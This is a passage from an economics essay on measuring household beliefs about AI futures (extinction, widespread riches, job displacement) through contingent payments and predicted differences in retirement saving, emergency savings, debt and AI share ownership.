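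Offering a household a guaranteed later payment would also reveal nothing about its beliefs if it has already adjusted its saving to them, because it then values money now and money later at the market rate. For example, the two-period household that saw a 10 percent chance each of extinction, riches and displacement saved 28.9. At that level of saving, it values a promise of $100 later at exactly $100 now, just as it did before it had heard of AI.

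Payments that depend on what happens would reveal more. The value today of $100 paid only in future j is

100 × βπ_j u′(c_j) / u′(c_now),

where π_j is the probability of that future. For the same household:

| $100 later, but only if | Value now |
|---|---|
| AI hasn't affected the household | $72 |
| AI has taken its work | $25 |
| AI has made it rich | $3 |

The household thinks displacement and riches are equally likely, but it would pay about eight times as much for a dollar received in the event of displacement, when it would need the money. Someone who feared only extinction would place a low value on all three payments relative to their savings, unless they had already started saving less. Someone who only wanted to sound worried in a survey would have to spend money to do so.

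The payments would have to depend on something public, since people could pretend to have lost their work to AI. Researchers might choose a large fall in employment in the person's occupation, or a year in which the economy grows by more than 10 percent. Neither would exactly match a household's own situation. Regulators might also regard the arrangement as gambling. Like the original experiment, this one would measure how people value small payments, which is only indirectly related to how much of their pay they save. It would work best as a check on the survey answers in one of the larger studies.

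### Patterns that separate the beliefs

A change in total saving doesn't show which belief caused it. But different beliefs should affect different accounts and different people, and researchers could write down these predictions before looking at the data.

The most useful comparison is between retirement and emergency savings. Someone who expects extinction or abundance in 20 years can stop paying into a pension, but still needs money in case the boiler breaks next winter. Fear of a layoff should raise emergency savings, while fear of a permanent loss of pay should also raise pension contributions, as it may have done in Luxembourg. Worried Americans gave the opposite answer to the Boston Fed, but its question was about saving in general, so it can't separate these cases.

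Employers who match workers' pension contributions make this comparison harder. A match of 50 cents per dollar exactly offsets a one-in-three chance of extinction, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Many pessimists should therefore keep contributing up to the limit of the match, so researchers should look at contributions above that limit.

Retired people have no wages to lose, so fear of displacement shouldn't affect their saving unless they expect to support their children. Fear of extinction or hope of riches could lead them to spend faster. Among young workers who save nothing and can't borrow, only fear of displacement should change saving.

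People who expect extinction and people who expect riches are hard to tell apart by their saving alone, but whether they buy AI shares may help. The shares would be worthless after extinction, but someone who expected an AI boom might buy them if they thought the price would rise enough to make up for extra money mattering less to them once they were rich. Workers worried that AI will take their jobs might buy the same shares as insurance, so researchers would have to look at the rest of the buyers' finances. Someone who buys AI shares while paying off debt is probably worried about work, while someone who borrows to buy them is probably hoping for a boom.

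| What to measure | Fear of extinction | Hope of riches for everyone | Fear of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement saving beyond any employer match | Falls | Falls | Rises if people expect a permanent loss of pay |
| Emergency savings | Little change until the expected date is near | Little change until the expected date is near | Rise |
| Debt | Rises, especially loans due late | Rises, especially loans due late | Falls |
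| Ownership of AI shares | No reason to buy more | Rises only if people expect very large gains | Rises if people see the shares as insurance |
| Retired people | Spend faster | Spend faster | Little change |
| Young workers with no savings | No change in saving | No change in saving | Start to save |
| Parents compared with other people | Cut saving at least as much, because no heirs would survive | Cut saving at least as much, if their children would be rich too | Save more, if their children's jobs are also at risk |
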